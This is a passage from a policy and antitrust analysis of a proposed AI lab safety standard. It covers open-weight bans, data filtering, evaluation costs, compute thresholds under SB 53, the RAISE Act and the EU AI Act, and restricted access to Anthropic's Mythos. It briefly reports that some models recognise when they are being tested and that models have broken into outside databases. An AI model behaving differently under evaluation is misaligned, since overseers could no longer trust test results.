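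One incident cannot show whether open weights help defenders more than attackers overall. Hugging Face says its experience is no argument against safeguards on hosted models. The labs could also reply that they can give trusted defenders less restricted versions of their models, as a later section discusses. That would end the refusals, but a defender would still have to send its stolen passwords to another company during an emergency.

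### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

The case for keeping weights closed would be much weaker if developers could make weights that stayed safe after publication. Most safeguards teach a finished model to refuse certain requests. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to stop models from learning dangerous biology. They removed documents related to biological threats from the training data and trained models from scratch on the rest. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents, and filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

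The filtered models scored about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on the removed subjects. When O'Brien and colleagues trained them on the missing material, the models resisted learning it for up to 10,000 training steps, totaling 300 million tokens (short pieces of text). That is more than ten times as much training as models with the best existing safeguards could resist.

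These models had only 6.9 billion parameters and were weak for their size. The tests used multiple-choice questions on harmless knowledge related to biological threats, so they did not measure whether anyone could build a weapon. A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone supplied. Filtering seems to work for specialised facts but not for tendencies such as producing abusive text. It may also work less well for cyberattacks, because the skills overlap with ordinary programming.

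OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company roughly halved the material from several biology-related datasets, but the model still did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. This does not contradict O'Brien and colleagues, because a model can still learn a subject from half the material. A court should therefore want test results for the finished model, not just evidence that the developer filtered its data.

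Amodei's July statement mentions promising ways to make open-weight models safer, including research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separate modules. The labs therefore could not dismiss filtering as their competitors' invention. If such methods work on large models, a rule that ignores them will be harder to defend.

### What closure would cost companies that adapt models

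Requiring closed weights would also affect companies that adapt general models for specialist work. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyses one such specialist and one developer of a general model. The developer chooses how open to make its model, from just above 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open), and the specialist then decides how much to invest in improving it. Openness makes improvement cheaper for the specialist, but the specialist pays more of the running costs. The developer loses some revenue by opening the model but gains reputation and saves on hosting.

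With the simple cost functions that Qiu and colleagues use, the performance of the adapted model is:

α₁ = α₀ + ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω] / 2

Here α₀ is the model's original performance, ω is its openness, δ sets the developer's share of revenue and c is the running cost. Suppose α₀ is 1, δ is 0.5 and c is 0.01. The specialist then improves performance by about 19 percent if ω is 0.5, but by only about 0.25 percent if ω is 0.01, because adapting a nearly closed model costs too much. In the full model the two companies also bargain over δ, which this example holds constant.

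Qiu and colleagues then add a regulator that penalises developers whose models are not open enough, much as the European Union's AI Act exempts some open-source models from duties that others must meet. They find three possible results:

- If the penalty is too small for the openness required, the developer keeps the model closed and pays. Both companies are worse off. If both the penalty and the required openness are very high, the developer may withdraw the model altogether.
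- If the original model is weak, the right penalty can make both companies better off, because the specialist improves the model enough to increase everyone's revenue.
- If the original model is strong, a sufficient penalty can make the developer open it. The specialist gains and the developer loses.

Requirement (a) does the opposite by penalising openness, so these results do not directly predict its effects. The analysis also leaves out safety and competition between several general developers. Its most useful finding for an antitrust case is that, without regulation, developers of strong models generally prefer to keep them closed because they can earn plenty from subscriptions and licences. Requirement (a) would then place almost no burden on the labs, which would have kept their models closed anyway, but it could eliminate an open-weight competitor's entire business model.

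### Three versions of the rule

The labs could write a rule on open weights in three ways. A total ban would forbid all members and applicants to publish weights. A capability ban, which requirement (a) amounts to, would forbid publishing the weights of models that score above a set level. A release test would let a developer publish after showing that the weights would add little risk of misuse, even if someone modified them. The table applies each version to four invented models. It assumes that the score used for the capability ban is that of the model as released, which requirement (a) does not specify.

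| Model | Total ban | Capability ban | Release test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small translation model | Closed | Open | Open |
| Model with a dangerous ability that other downloadable models already have | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Model that seems harmless as released but is dangerous after further training | Closed | Open | Closed |
| Model that would give attackers a serious new ability | Closed | Closed | Closed |

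The total ban would be very hard to defend because it covers models that could not help anyone commit a serious attack. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which takes the risks of advanced open-weight models seriously, points out that even the ten most downloaded models differ too much in capability and risk to be put in a single category. All three labs have also publicly opposed such a ban, Anthropic in its own statement and the other two by signing the letter.

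A capability ban fits the hazard better, especially if the score comes from tests that measure a specific danger and that outsiders can repeat. To defend such a ban, the labs could point out that published weights can't be recalled, and could cite the agencies' cyber tests and Z.ai's acceptance of stricter limits for open weights. The loss of human control over AI would be a weaker justification, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes that danger worse.

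The capability ban's main weakness is that once a model reaches the limit, its developer has no chance to show that equally dangerous models are already available or that its own safeguards would last. The limit could also look suspicious, for example if SAFA set it just below Kimi K3's score without evidence that models become dangerous at that level.

The labs would also have to explain why a closed model with the same score could stay on sale. They would answer that monitoring and other controls reduce its risk, which is reasonable if they can show that those controls work. Equal treatment should mean accepting the same remaining risk from open and closed models, so different limits can be fair. But without evidence about how often people get around the controls on closed models, the labs would only be assuming that those models carry less risk.

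The release test is the easiest of the three to defend. It measures the danger directly, gives open-weight developers a way to comply, and resembles what the labs have said or done. Anthropic asked for testing of both open and closed models, and OpenAI published gpt-oss after estimating the worst that someone could do with it. Those examples would also help a developer challenge a capability ban, because they suggest that a less restrictive alternative is practical.

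The release test also has an advantage in court because it excludes fewer models, which makes substantial harm to competition less likely. The labs need a justification only if the developer first proves such harm. Under all three versions, judges may refuse to count the safety of people who never bought a model as part of that justification.

If SAFA let the labs choose the testers and decide what counted as a small risk, the labs could fail every serious competitor. Testers can also fail to make a model dangerous when someone else could. If safeguards in published weights remain easy to remove, the release test will keep most models with dangerous new abilities closed, just as a capability ban would. The remaining difference is that a developer could pass the test by leaving dangerous knowledge out of its model, or apply again once similar models were widely available.

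### Delays and staged release

A developer whose model fails a release test does not have to keep it closed forever. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Green-zone models are suitable for full publication, while developers suspend the release of red-zone models. For yellow-zone models, Tse and colleagues suggest options such as access for vetted researchers or a hosted service while evaluation of the weights continues. Z.ai used a similar approach for GLM-5.3. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then gave a wider group access through its own service, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations.

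A staged release gives defenders time to prepare and testers a chance to find problems while the developer can still fix them. But it only postpones the developer's loss of control over the model, so it works better against dangers that defenders can address quickly. Within weeks or months, software companies can repair many of the flaws that a new model finds. If Amodei is right that defences against a new virus take years, a short delay would achieve little against that threat.

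Suppose SAFA allowed a developer to publish weights once closed models of similar ability had been on sale for six months. On AISI's estimates, an open-weight model that trailed by seven months could be released immediately, while one that trailed by four months would have to wait two more. To justify permanent closure by the risk of cyberattacks, the labs would have to explain why it was substantially safer than this delay. Two months is still a long time for a developer whose model may be out of date within a year.

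### Should open-weight developers be exempt?

In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) rejects the argument, made by some supporters of open models, that the models' public benefits justify lighter rules. He is a former lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its models, and he sees value in openness. But he argues that sharing the result of a harmful or unlawful act does not make the act acceptable. He would make an exception only for non-profit scientific research, with non-commercial licences and access limited to verified researchers.

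Atkinson writes mostly about copyright, privacy and similar laws, not private safety standards. His argument still supports testing open-weight models as carefully as closed ones, and Mistral could not reasonably demand to skip a test that Google had to pass. But it does not support banning open weights entirely, because a ban would hold open-weight developers to a stricter standard no matter how safe their models were.

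In August the US administration exempted American open-weight models from its voluntary review of new frontier models, according to Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. The exemption would make it harder for the labs to present a rule requiring closed weights as an extension of federal policy, though it does not show that open-weight models are safe.

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 paper from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative research organisation, would reverse requirement (a). Labs that wanted antitrust protection for their cooperation on security would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Customers would have more free models to choose from, and the labs could hardly claim that open weights were too dangerous in principle. A small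 open-weight developer might be worse off, because it would have to compete with the labs' free models and the protection would make it harder to sue the labs.

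## Evaluation costs and compute thresholds

A developer that keeps its weights closed satisfies requirement (a) of the sample standard, but requirement (b) still makes it pay for outside evaluations once its model passes the compute threshold in requirement (c). Whether this excludes anyone depends mostly on how much the evaluations cost and how high the threshold is. Labs rarely publish what they spend on testing, so any estimate has to start from the cost of each part of an evaluation.

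### What an evaluation costs

Automated tests can be very cheap. In *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of AI agents that work together, 50 attempts at a coding task cost about $41. The whole study cost about $8,000, including runs left out of the paper.

Tests cost more when a model must work for a long time on each task. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a public leaderboard that cost about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts by nine models at nine sets of tasks, or about $4,400 a model. The most expensive runs cost roughly 10,000 times as much as the cheapest. For some models, one run of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, costs thousands of dollars, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). These tests mostly measure general ability, but tests of hacking ability involve similarly long tasks.

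Ben Cottier, a researcher who studies AI trends, suggests in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that thorough and timely testing of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year. This rough estimate may apply better to the whole field than to any one developer.

For many developers, staff would probably cost more than computing. Five specialists at an assumed $400,000 each, including overheads, would cost $2 million a year. Studies with human subjects add to the cost. To find out whether a model helps a beginner with a dangerous task, testers compare people who have the model with people who do not. OpenAI recruited 100 people for a study of this kind on biological threats, published in 2024. Paying 100 people $100 an hour for ten hours would cost $100,000, excluding the cost of designing the tasks and grading the answers. A study with weeks of laboratory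 work could cost many times more.

Auditors' fees are the hardest part to estimate, because developers do not always pay the full cost. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the documents that labs publish about new models. The labs did 68 percent of these themselves. The few outside evaluators got most of their money from a small group of foundations, companies and governments. In some cases the developer helped fund its own evaluator. A newcomer without such connections might face a higher price.

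A developer might also face a queue for evaluation. Evaluators were already struggling to keep up in July 2026, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Suppose SAFA's approved auditors can test 40 models a year and developers submit 60. After a year, 20 models would be waiting, and the next applicant would wait about six months.

California's legislators expected a shortage of auditors. An earlier version of the state's AI safety law, SB 53, would have required yearly outside audits, but only from 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law left the audits out. De Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* reports that the state has since decided to certify AI auditors, with a full registry due by January 2029. If SAFA demanded certified audits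 in 2027, a developer still waiting for an auditor could cite those dates to show that the labs should have foreseen the problem.

The tests themselves need not take long. The longest continuous access OpenAI gave any outside evaluator before releasing GPT-5 was between two and three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Each week of delay costs a leading lab more revenue, but a small developer may lose more of its model's useful life. If a model stays competitive for six months, a three-week test uses up about 12 percent of that time, and a six-month wait to be tested uses up all of it.

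The computing cost of testing depends on the model and is low for small, cheap models. The costs of staff, human studies and auditors depend mainly on which dangers the testers look for. Like the $5 million bill in the earlier example, these costs are the greatest burden for developers with few sales.

### Who could pay

The table compares three possible yearly evaluation bills with the revenue or budget of three kinds of developer. Press reports put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at about $13 billion and Cohere's annual recurring revenue at about $240 million. The bills, the small open-weight team and its $5 million budget are invented. The lowest bill would pay for automated tests and a little staff time. The highest would pay for specialists, human studies and an outside auditor.

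| Developer | Revenue or budget | $50,000 bill | $1 million bill | $5 million bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $13 billion | 0.0004% | 0.008% | 0.04% |
| Cohere | $240 million | 0.02% | 0.4% | 2% |
| Small open-weight team | $5 million | 1% | 20% | 100% |

The highest bill is 100 times the lowest, and the published figures do not show which is closest to what SAFA would require. Comparing the bills with revenue also understates the burden, since a company that spends everything it earns has nothing left for tests. Still, Cohere could pay even the highest bill, and only the small team would clearly have to stop.

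### How training computation adds up

The small team would owe nothing under the sample standard if its model stayed below the compute threshold. A common approximation for training computation is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to improve it. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs:

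6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The European Union uses compute thresholds of 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, while California and New York use 10²⁶ FLOP. The table shows which models would exceed them.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Computation (FLOP) | Highest line crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 10²³ |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
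| 120 billion | 15 trillion | 1.08 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 400 billion | 45 trillion | 1.08 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1.2 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.08 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the 10²⁵ threshold. Counting every parameter would give 6 × 10²⁵, so the same model could fall above or below the threshold if a standard did not specify which parameters to count. The formula also leaves out later training, such as reinforcement learning, which can be substantial.

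If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million, while a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million. A $5 million evaluation would add about 4 percent to the cost of the larger run and 36 percent to that of the smaller one. A developer that can afford the larger run can usually afford the evaluation too, but one that could barely afford the smaller run might not be able to.

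### Three laws with thresholds

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²³ for basic duties, more than 10²⁵ for duties on "systemic risk" |
| Revenue limit for the heaviest duties | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year | None |
| Later training | Counts towards the total | Counts towards the total | A modifier takes on duties if it adds more than a third of the original computation |

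*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires every developer of a model above the compute threshold to publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents. Developers whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, is above the limit must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. They must explain how they use outside evaluators, but they do not have to hire any.

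New York copied most of this design when it amended the RAISE Act in March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. It also does not cover companies that only use or host other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI.

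In the EU, developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP must assess and reduce systemic risks, which include threats to safety and loss of control over the model. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that free and open-source models can be exempt from some of the basic duties, but not if they are models with systemic risk. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

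The laws differ most in how they treat a company that modifies someone else's model. Suppose a start-up downloads a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and adds 2 × 10²⁵ of its own. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the result counts as a frontier model in California. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the count as cumulative. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power the company itself has used, which here is only 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On that reading, neither company has any duties, because the original developer also used less than the threshold. A court might read the definition more broadly.

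The start-up would also avoid a model provider's duties in the EU, because it has added only 22 percent of the original computation. Those duties would apply if it added more than 3 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A company that can't find out how much computation the original model took can use a third of the relevant EU threshold, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson said that companies making small changes should not bear all the duties of the original developer. Most specialist versions of open-weight models are far below the limit. Training DeepSeek-V3 on another billion tokens, for example, would add less than 0.01 percent to its original computation.

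None of these laws goes as far as requirement (b), which makes every developer above the threshold buy a fixed set of outside evaluations. The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closest, but it excuses developers whose model is no riskier than one already assessed, or who looked for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The labs could not defend requirement (b) just by adopting California's threshold, because a threshold that is reasonable for publishing a report may be too low for a test that costs $5 million.

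### Do thresholds spare small developers?

The labs would answer that a compute threshold protects small firms better than almost any other rule. A developer can work out before training whether it will exceed the threshold. SB 53 tells the state's technology department to value this predictability when it reviews the law's definitions, along with simplicity and outsiders' ability to check. The legislature also said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for this but warns that its value depends on California keeping the definition current.

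The warning matters because computation keeps getting cheaper. If its price halves every two years, the $139 million training run in the example will cost about $35 million after four years, and many more companies will be able to afford it. New York's original law would have dealt with this by covering a model only if its computing had also cost more than $100 million. The amendments removed that condition, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). California's technology department must recommend any changes to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year thereafter, but the legislature does not have to adopt them.

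The EU's 10²⁵ threshold is already outdated. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. A year earlier, France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, a separate category, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The 10²⁵ threshold appears to remain in place.

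Cheaper training does not make a model safer, so a fixed compute threshold may be working as intended even as it covers more companies each year. To defend the threshold, the labs would have to show that models just above it are still dangerous. If similar models have been freely available for two years, expensive testing of another one may reduce very little risk.

A more serious problem is that training compute is an imperfect sign of danger, and new evidence suggests it is becoming less reliable. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to company statements discussed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The figure includes later training. A commenter there infers that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, probably took more. If the sample standard used California's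 threshold, many of Anthropic's capable models would need no evaluation.

Developers can also make a finished model more capable by running it for longer on each answer, which doesn't count toward training compute. Distillation can give a small model some of a large one's ability. New York's original law covered models distilled from frontier models, but the amendments removed that rule too. The rule would have covered some dangerous models that took little compute to train, along with many small developers whose models were harmless.

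Leading labs might also choose a threshold that covers their nearest challenger. Suppose a leading lab trains its best model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and its closest competitor uses 1.2 × 10²⁶. A threshold of 2 × 10²⁶ covers only the leading lab's model, while a threshold of 10²⁶ covers both. The lower threshold makes sense if both models are dangerous, but it would look suspicious if the labs had planned to use the higher one and switched a week after the competitor announced its model, with no new evidence about risk.

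A leading lab could gain an advantage from a compute threshold without changing it. Suppose the lab's secret training methods let it reach a certain level of ability with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while a competitor needs 1.6 × 10²⁶. With a threshold of 10²⁶, only the competitor pays for the evaluations, although the two models are equally capable. This reverses the usual argument about thresholds, because the leader is the one exempted.

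Anthropic does not seem to be pursuing that strategy. In October 2026 it was circulating a draft federal bill with a lower threshold of 10²⁵, which would probably cover many of the Claude models that fall below California's. David Sacks objected that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The legal protection for lobbying would cover this bill, but not a private agreement with Google and OpenAI on the same threshold. The labs would also struggle to find a single threshold that avoided both objections, because a high one misses leading developers that use compute efficiently and a low one reaches small companies.

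### Would the tests survive a legal challenge?

Requirement (b) is weakest where it calls for a fixed set of evaluations. A model trained mainly to write software might need thorough tests of its hacking ability but not a $100,000 study of whether it helps beginners grow viruses. If SAFA required the study anyway, the developer could argue that the study had no connection with any hazard. The labs could reply that general-purpose models often have abilities their developers did not intend. That would justify a quick check for every danger, but not the most expensive test.

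The developer would also look for unequal treatment. The labs do most of their evaluations themselves, so a rule that let them use internal results but required outside tests from everyone else would be strong evidence of pretext. Requirement (b) avoids this problem as long as the labs submit their own models to the same outside tests.

The threshold in (c) creates a different inequality, because it exempts a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP but not an equally capable one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future. But every numerical threshold treats some similar cases differently, and courts do not require a standard to be perfect. A developer just above the threshold would have a stronger case if it showed that the labs had no reason for choosing that number, or that they refused to exempt a model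 after tests had shown it to be harmless.

Compute thresholds also make it harder to prove harm to competition, because companies below the threshold can keep selling substitutes unless cloud providers require them to have a certificate too.

Government rules could reduce the share of evaluation costs for which the labs are responsible. In November 2026, California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the state eventually required $3 million of testing and SAFA's requirements brought the total to $5 million, a developer could blame the labs only for the extra $2 million.

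The developer could point to SB 53 as an obvious less restrictive alternative, under which each company chooses its own tests and publishes the results. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to manage risks while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. But it notes that once-hypothetical dangers, such as models breaking into outside databases, have become real since the law passed. The labs could cite those incidents to argue that disclosure is not enough. They could add that some models now recognise when someone is testing them, a problem that evaluators described to Axios. A cheap automated test may reveal little about how such a model behaves outside the test.

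### Cheaper ways to test

If developers shared a set of tests, they would not each have to design their own. ORBIT is built partly from public datasets, most of which have permissive licences, so even a small team could afford to run tests of this kind. But developers can train their models on public tests and score well without making them safer. Nobody should publish detailed questions about biological weapons, either. An independent body could keep some tests secret, but someone would have to pay for its staff and secure computers.

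Governments could run the tests at public expense. CAISI and AISI were among the outside testers of GPT-5, and they can test an open-weight model after its release without the developer's help. But their capacity is limited, and they still need developers' cooperation to test models before release. Contractors could add capacity. Scale AI announced in *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* that it had agreed to test models alongside CAISI's predecessor. A few months later, in June 2025, Meta bought 49 percent of Scale, so Meta's competitors might no longer see Scale as neutral.

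Letting developers pay their evaluators raises a similar concern. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic's draft bill would let labs pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that hopes for more work still has a reason to please its largest customers. If those customers are the three labs, an outside developer might fear being tested more strictly than they are.

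Fees could instead rise with revenue. Suppose each developer pays 0.1 percent of its revenue, up to a maximum of $5 million. OpenAI would pay $5 million, Cohere $240,000 and the small team $5,000. At the maximum, OpenAI's fee would not rise with further sales, so it would put less upward pressure on OpenAI's prices than a charge on every unit sold. But if full tests cost $5 million for each of the three, the fees would fall almost $10 million short. New York makes large developers share the cost of its oversight office, which shows that such charges are workable, but it does not make them pay for a competitor's tests. Courts might reject an alternative that made the labs cover the whole shortfall.

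A capability trigger would save more money because it would reserve the expensive tests for models that show signs of danger. Suppose 20 models cross the compute threshold in a year. Full evaluations for all of them would cost $100 million. If each model first took a $50,000 screening test and only four went on to the full evaluation, the total would be $21 million. Hassabis's proposal also relies on test scores to identify frontier models, so it would be hard for the labs to call the idea impractical.

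Unlike a compute threshold, a capability trigger does not tell a developer before training whether it will face the full bill. A developer might also train its model to score just below the limit, and SAFA could set the limit to catch a particular competitor as easily as it could with computation. The screening test will miss some dangerous models too. If four of the 20 are dangerous and the test detects each with a probability of 95 percent, the chance that it misses at least one is:

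1 − 0.95⁴ = 19 percent

For most kinds of misuse, a court might well accept that risk to cut the bill by almost 80 percent. But if a single missed model could help someone start a pandemic, the labs would have a much better argument for running the full biological tests on every model above the threshold, while still using the cheap screen for everything else.

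## Access controls and approved-customer lists

Requirement (d) of the sample standard would make developers verify their customers' identity and purpose even if their models pass every test. The leading labs already take similar steps, since each decides who may use its own most capable models and they share information about users who try to copy those models. Requirement (d) goes further because it would bind every developer, including those whose users download the weights without opening an account.

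### When a company must deal with a competitor

A company acting alone can usually choose its customers, even if it is a monopolist turning away a competitor. The best-known exception is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands*.

Aspen Skiing ran three of the four mountains at a Colorado ski resort, and Highlands ran the fourth. In almost every season since 1962, the two companies had sold a joint six-day ticket, usually dividing the money according to how many skiers used each mountain. Highlands' share in the mid-1970s was between 13.2 and 18.5 percent. In 1978 Aspen Skiing offered a fixed 12.5 percent and would not negotiate. One of its directors later admitted advocating an offer that Highlands could not accept.

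Highlands tried to put together its own package, but Aspen Skiing refused to sell it lift tickets even at the full retail price. Highlands' market share fell from 20.5 percent to 11 percent in four years. A jury awarded Highlands $2.5 million, which the law tripled, and the Court upheld the verdict. Aspen Skiing had turned down easy sales, and the jury could reasonably conclude that it did so to weaken Highlands. The company claimed it did not want to be associated with an inferior service, but it offered little evidence for this and elsewhere worked with partners it considered inferior. A lab that refused to deal with a competitor because it was "unsafe" would need a better explanation.

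The U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004) made the exception very narrow. Congress had ordered Verizon, the main local telephone company in New York, to open its network to competitors. A law firm that bought telephone service from AT&T complained that Verizon filled competitors' orders late or not at all.

The Court held that this did not violate section 2 and placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. Aspen Skiing had ended a voluntary arrangement that was presumably profitable, whereas Verizon had dealt with its competitors only because the law required it. Aspen Skiing had also withheld something it already sold to the public, while Verizon did not otherwise sell the parts of its network. The Court worried that forced sharing would discourage investment and leave judges to set prices and terms.

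### Who got access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it judged the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside partners that would use the model for cyber defence, including Amazon, Apple, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay.

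On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

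Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) drew on four anonymous sources. They described frustration among firms left out of the first round that supply the systems controlling equipment such as water pumps and power grids. One source said that the people choosing partners had not been thinking about such systems. The complaint was about neglect rather than a plan to eliminate competitors, and the June expansion partly addressed it. Dragos, which protects industrial systems, was among the companies that then announced they had joined, according to SecurityWeek.

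Madhavi Singh made a more serious antitrust argument on ProMarket, a competition-policy site at the University of Chicago. She suggested that Glasswing could be an unlawful joint refusal to deal. Google could use Mythos to repair its browser before competitors could repair theirs, and CrowdStrike gained an advantage over smaller security firms. She also found the membership criteria unclear.

Singh is right that a head start can matter, but she gives no evidence that the partners helped decide who else got in. Accepting access is not the same as agreeing to keep others out. The case would be much stronger if Google had asked Anthropic to refuse a competing browser maker. Outsiders also got some of the benefit when Anthropic later let partners publish the flaws they found, despite earlier confidentiality terms, as ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reported.

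### Could a refused firm sue Anthropic?

A security firm that Anthropic turned away would probably have to rely on section 2, and it would first have to show that Anthropic had monopoly power. That would be difficult. OpenAI was already offering vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

Even if Anthropic were a monopolist, a firm that had never used Mythos could not claim that Anthropic had ended an existing arrangement with it. The firm could argue that Anthropic already sells Mythos to others, which makes the model more like the lift tickets in *Aspen Skiing* than the internal parts of Verizon's network in *Trinko*. In a law review note on *Trinko*, Schoen treats dealings with third parties as one possible standard for judging a refusal to deal. But Anthropic has an ordinary business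 reason to be selective, since a customer that misused the model could cause the company serious legal and commercial trouble.

Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, less than three months after it had judged existing safeguards insufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). But Fable sent some high-risk security requests, including some legitimate ones, to a weaker model, so a firm that needed to test real attacks still had to get approval for Mythos.

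Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which scans customers' code for flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the product now runs on the Mythos model. Security firms with similar products need Anthropic's approval for each one, and they cannot yet get approval for a product that lets customers write their own prompts. If Anthropic gave its own customers more freedom than it allowed its competitors' customers, its safety reason for the restrictions would look weaker. A claim like the one in *Aspen* would be most plausible if Anthropic cut off a long-standing customer just after the customer launched a competing product, even though the customer had passed every check and offered the full price.

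### Restrictions that came from the government

In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to its Mythos model further, apparently because of concerns about misuse and a shortage of computing power. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific legal authority to block the model's release, so Anthropic could in theory have refused. Anthropic chose to comply, but a company that follows such a request alone has not made an agreement with a competitor.

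On 12 June, the White House ordered that foreign nationals be shut out of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported. The controls lasted 18 days, according to Just Security. A foreign customer would have to blame the government for its losses in that period. An American customer could object that the order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic would have a good answer if it could not quickly tell which users were foreign.

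In *Trinko*, the Court would not infer a motive from Verizon's conduct in dealings that the law required. By similar reasoning, if the government orders a lab to refuse a sale, the refusal is poor evidence that the lab wants to exclude anyone.

The suspension gave competitors a sales argument, which Gomez (2026) used in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice* to promote Cohere's models. A standard that pushed customers towards hosted models would expose more of them to such interruptions.

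### Sharing information about distillation

The labs cooperate against adversarial distillation, the training of a model on a competitor's outputs without permission. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation attempts that broke their terms of service, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) adds that the labs considered imitations of their chatbots a possible national security threat.

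A lab working alone may miss a developer that spreads its requests across several companies. According to Just Security, useful clues include account details, network origins and patterns of behaviour. Labs could also compare hashed prompts, coded fingerprints that reveal a match without revealing the text.

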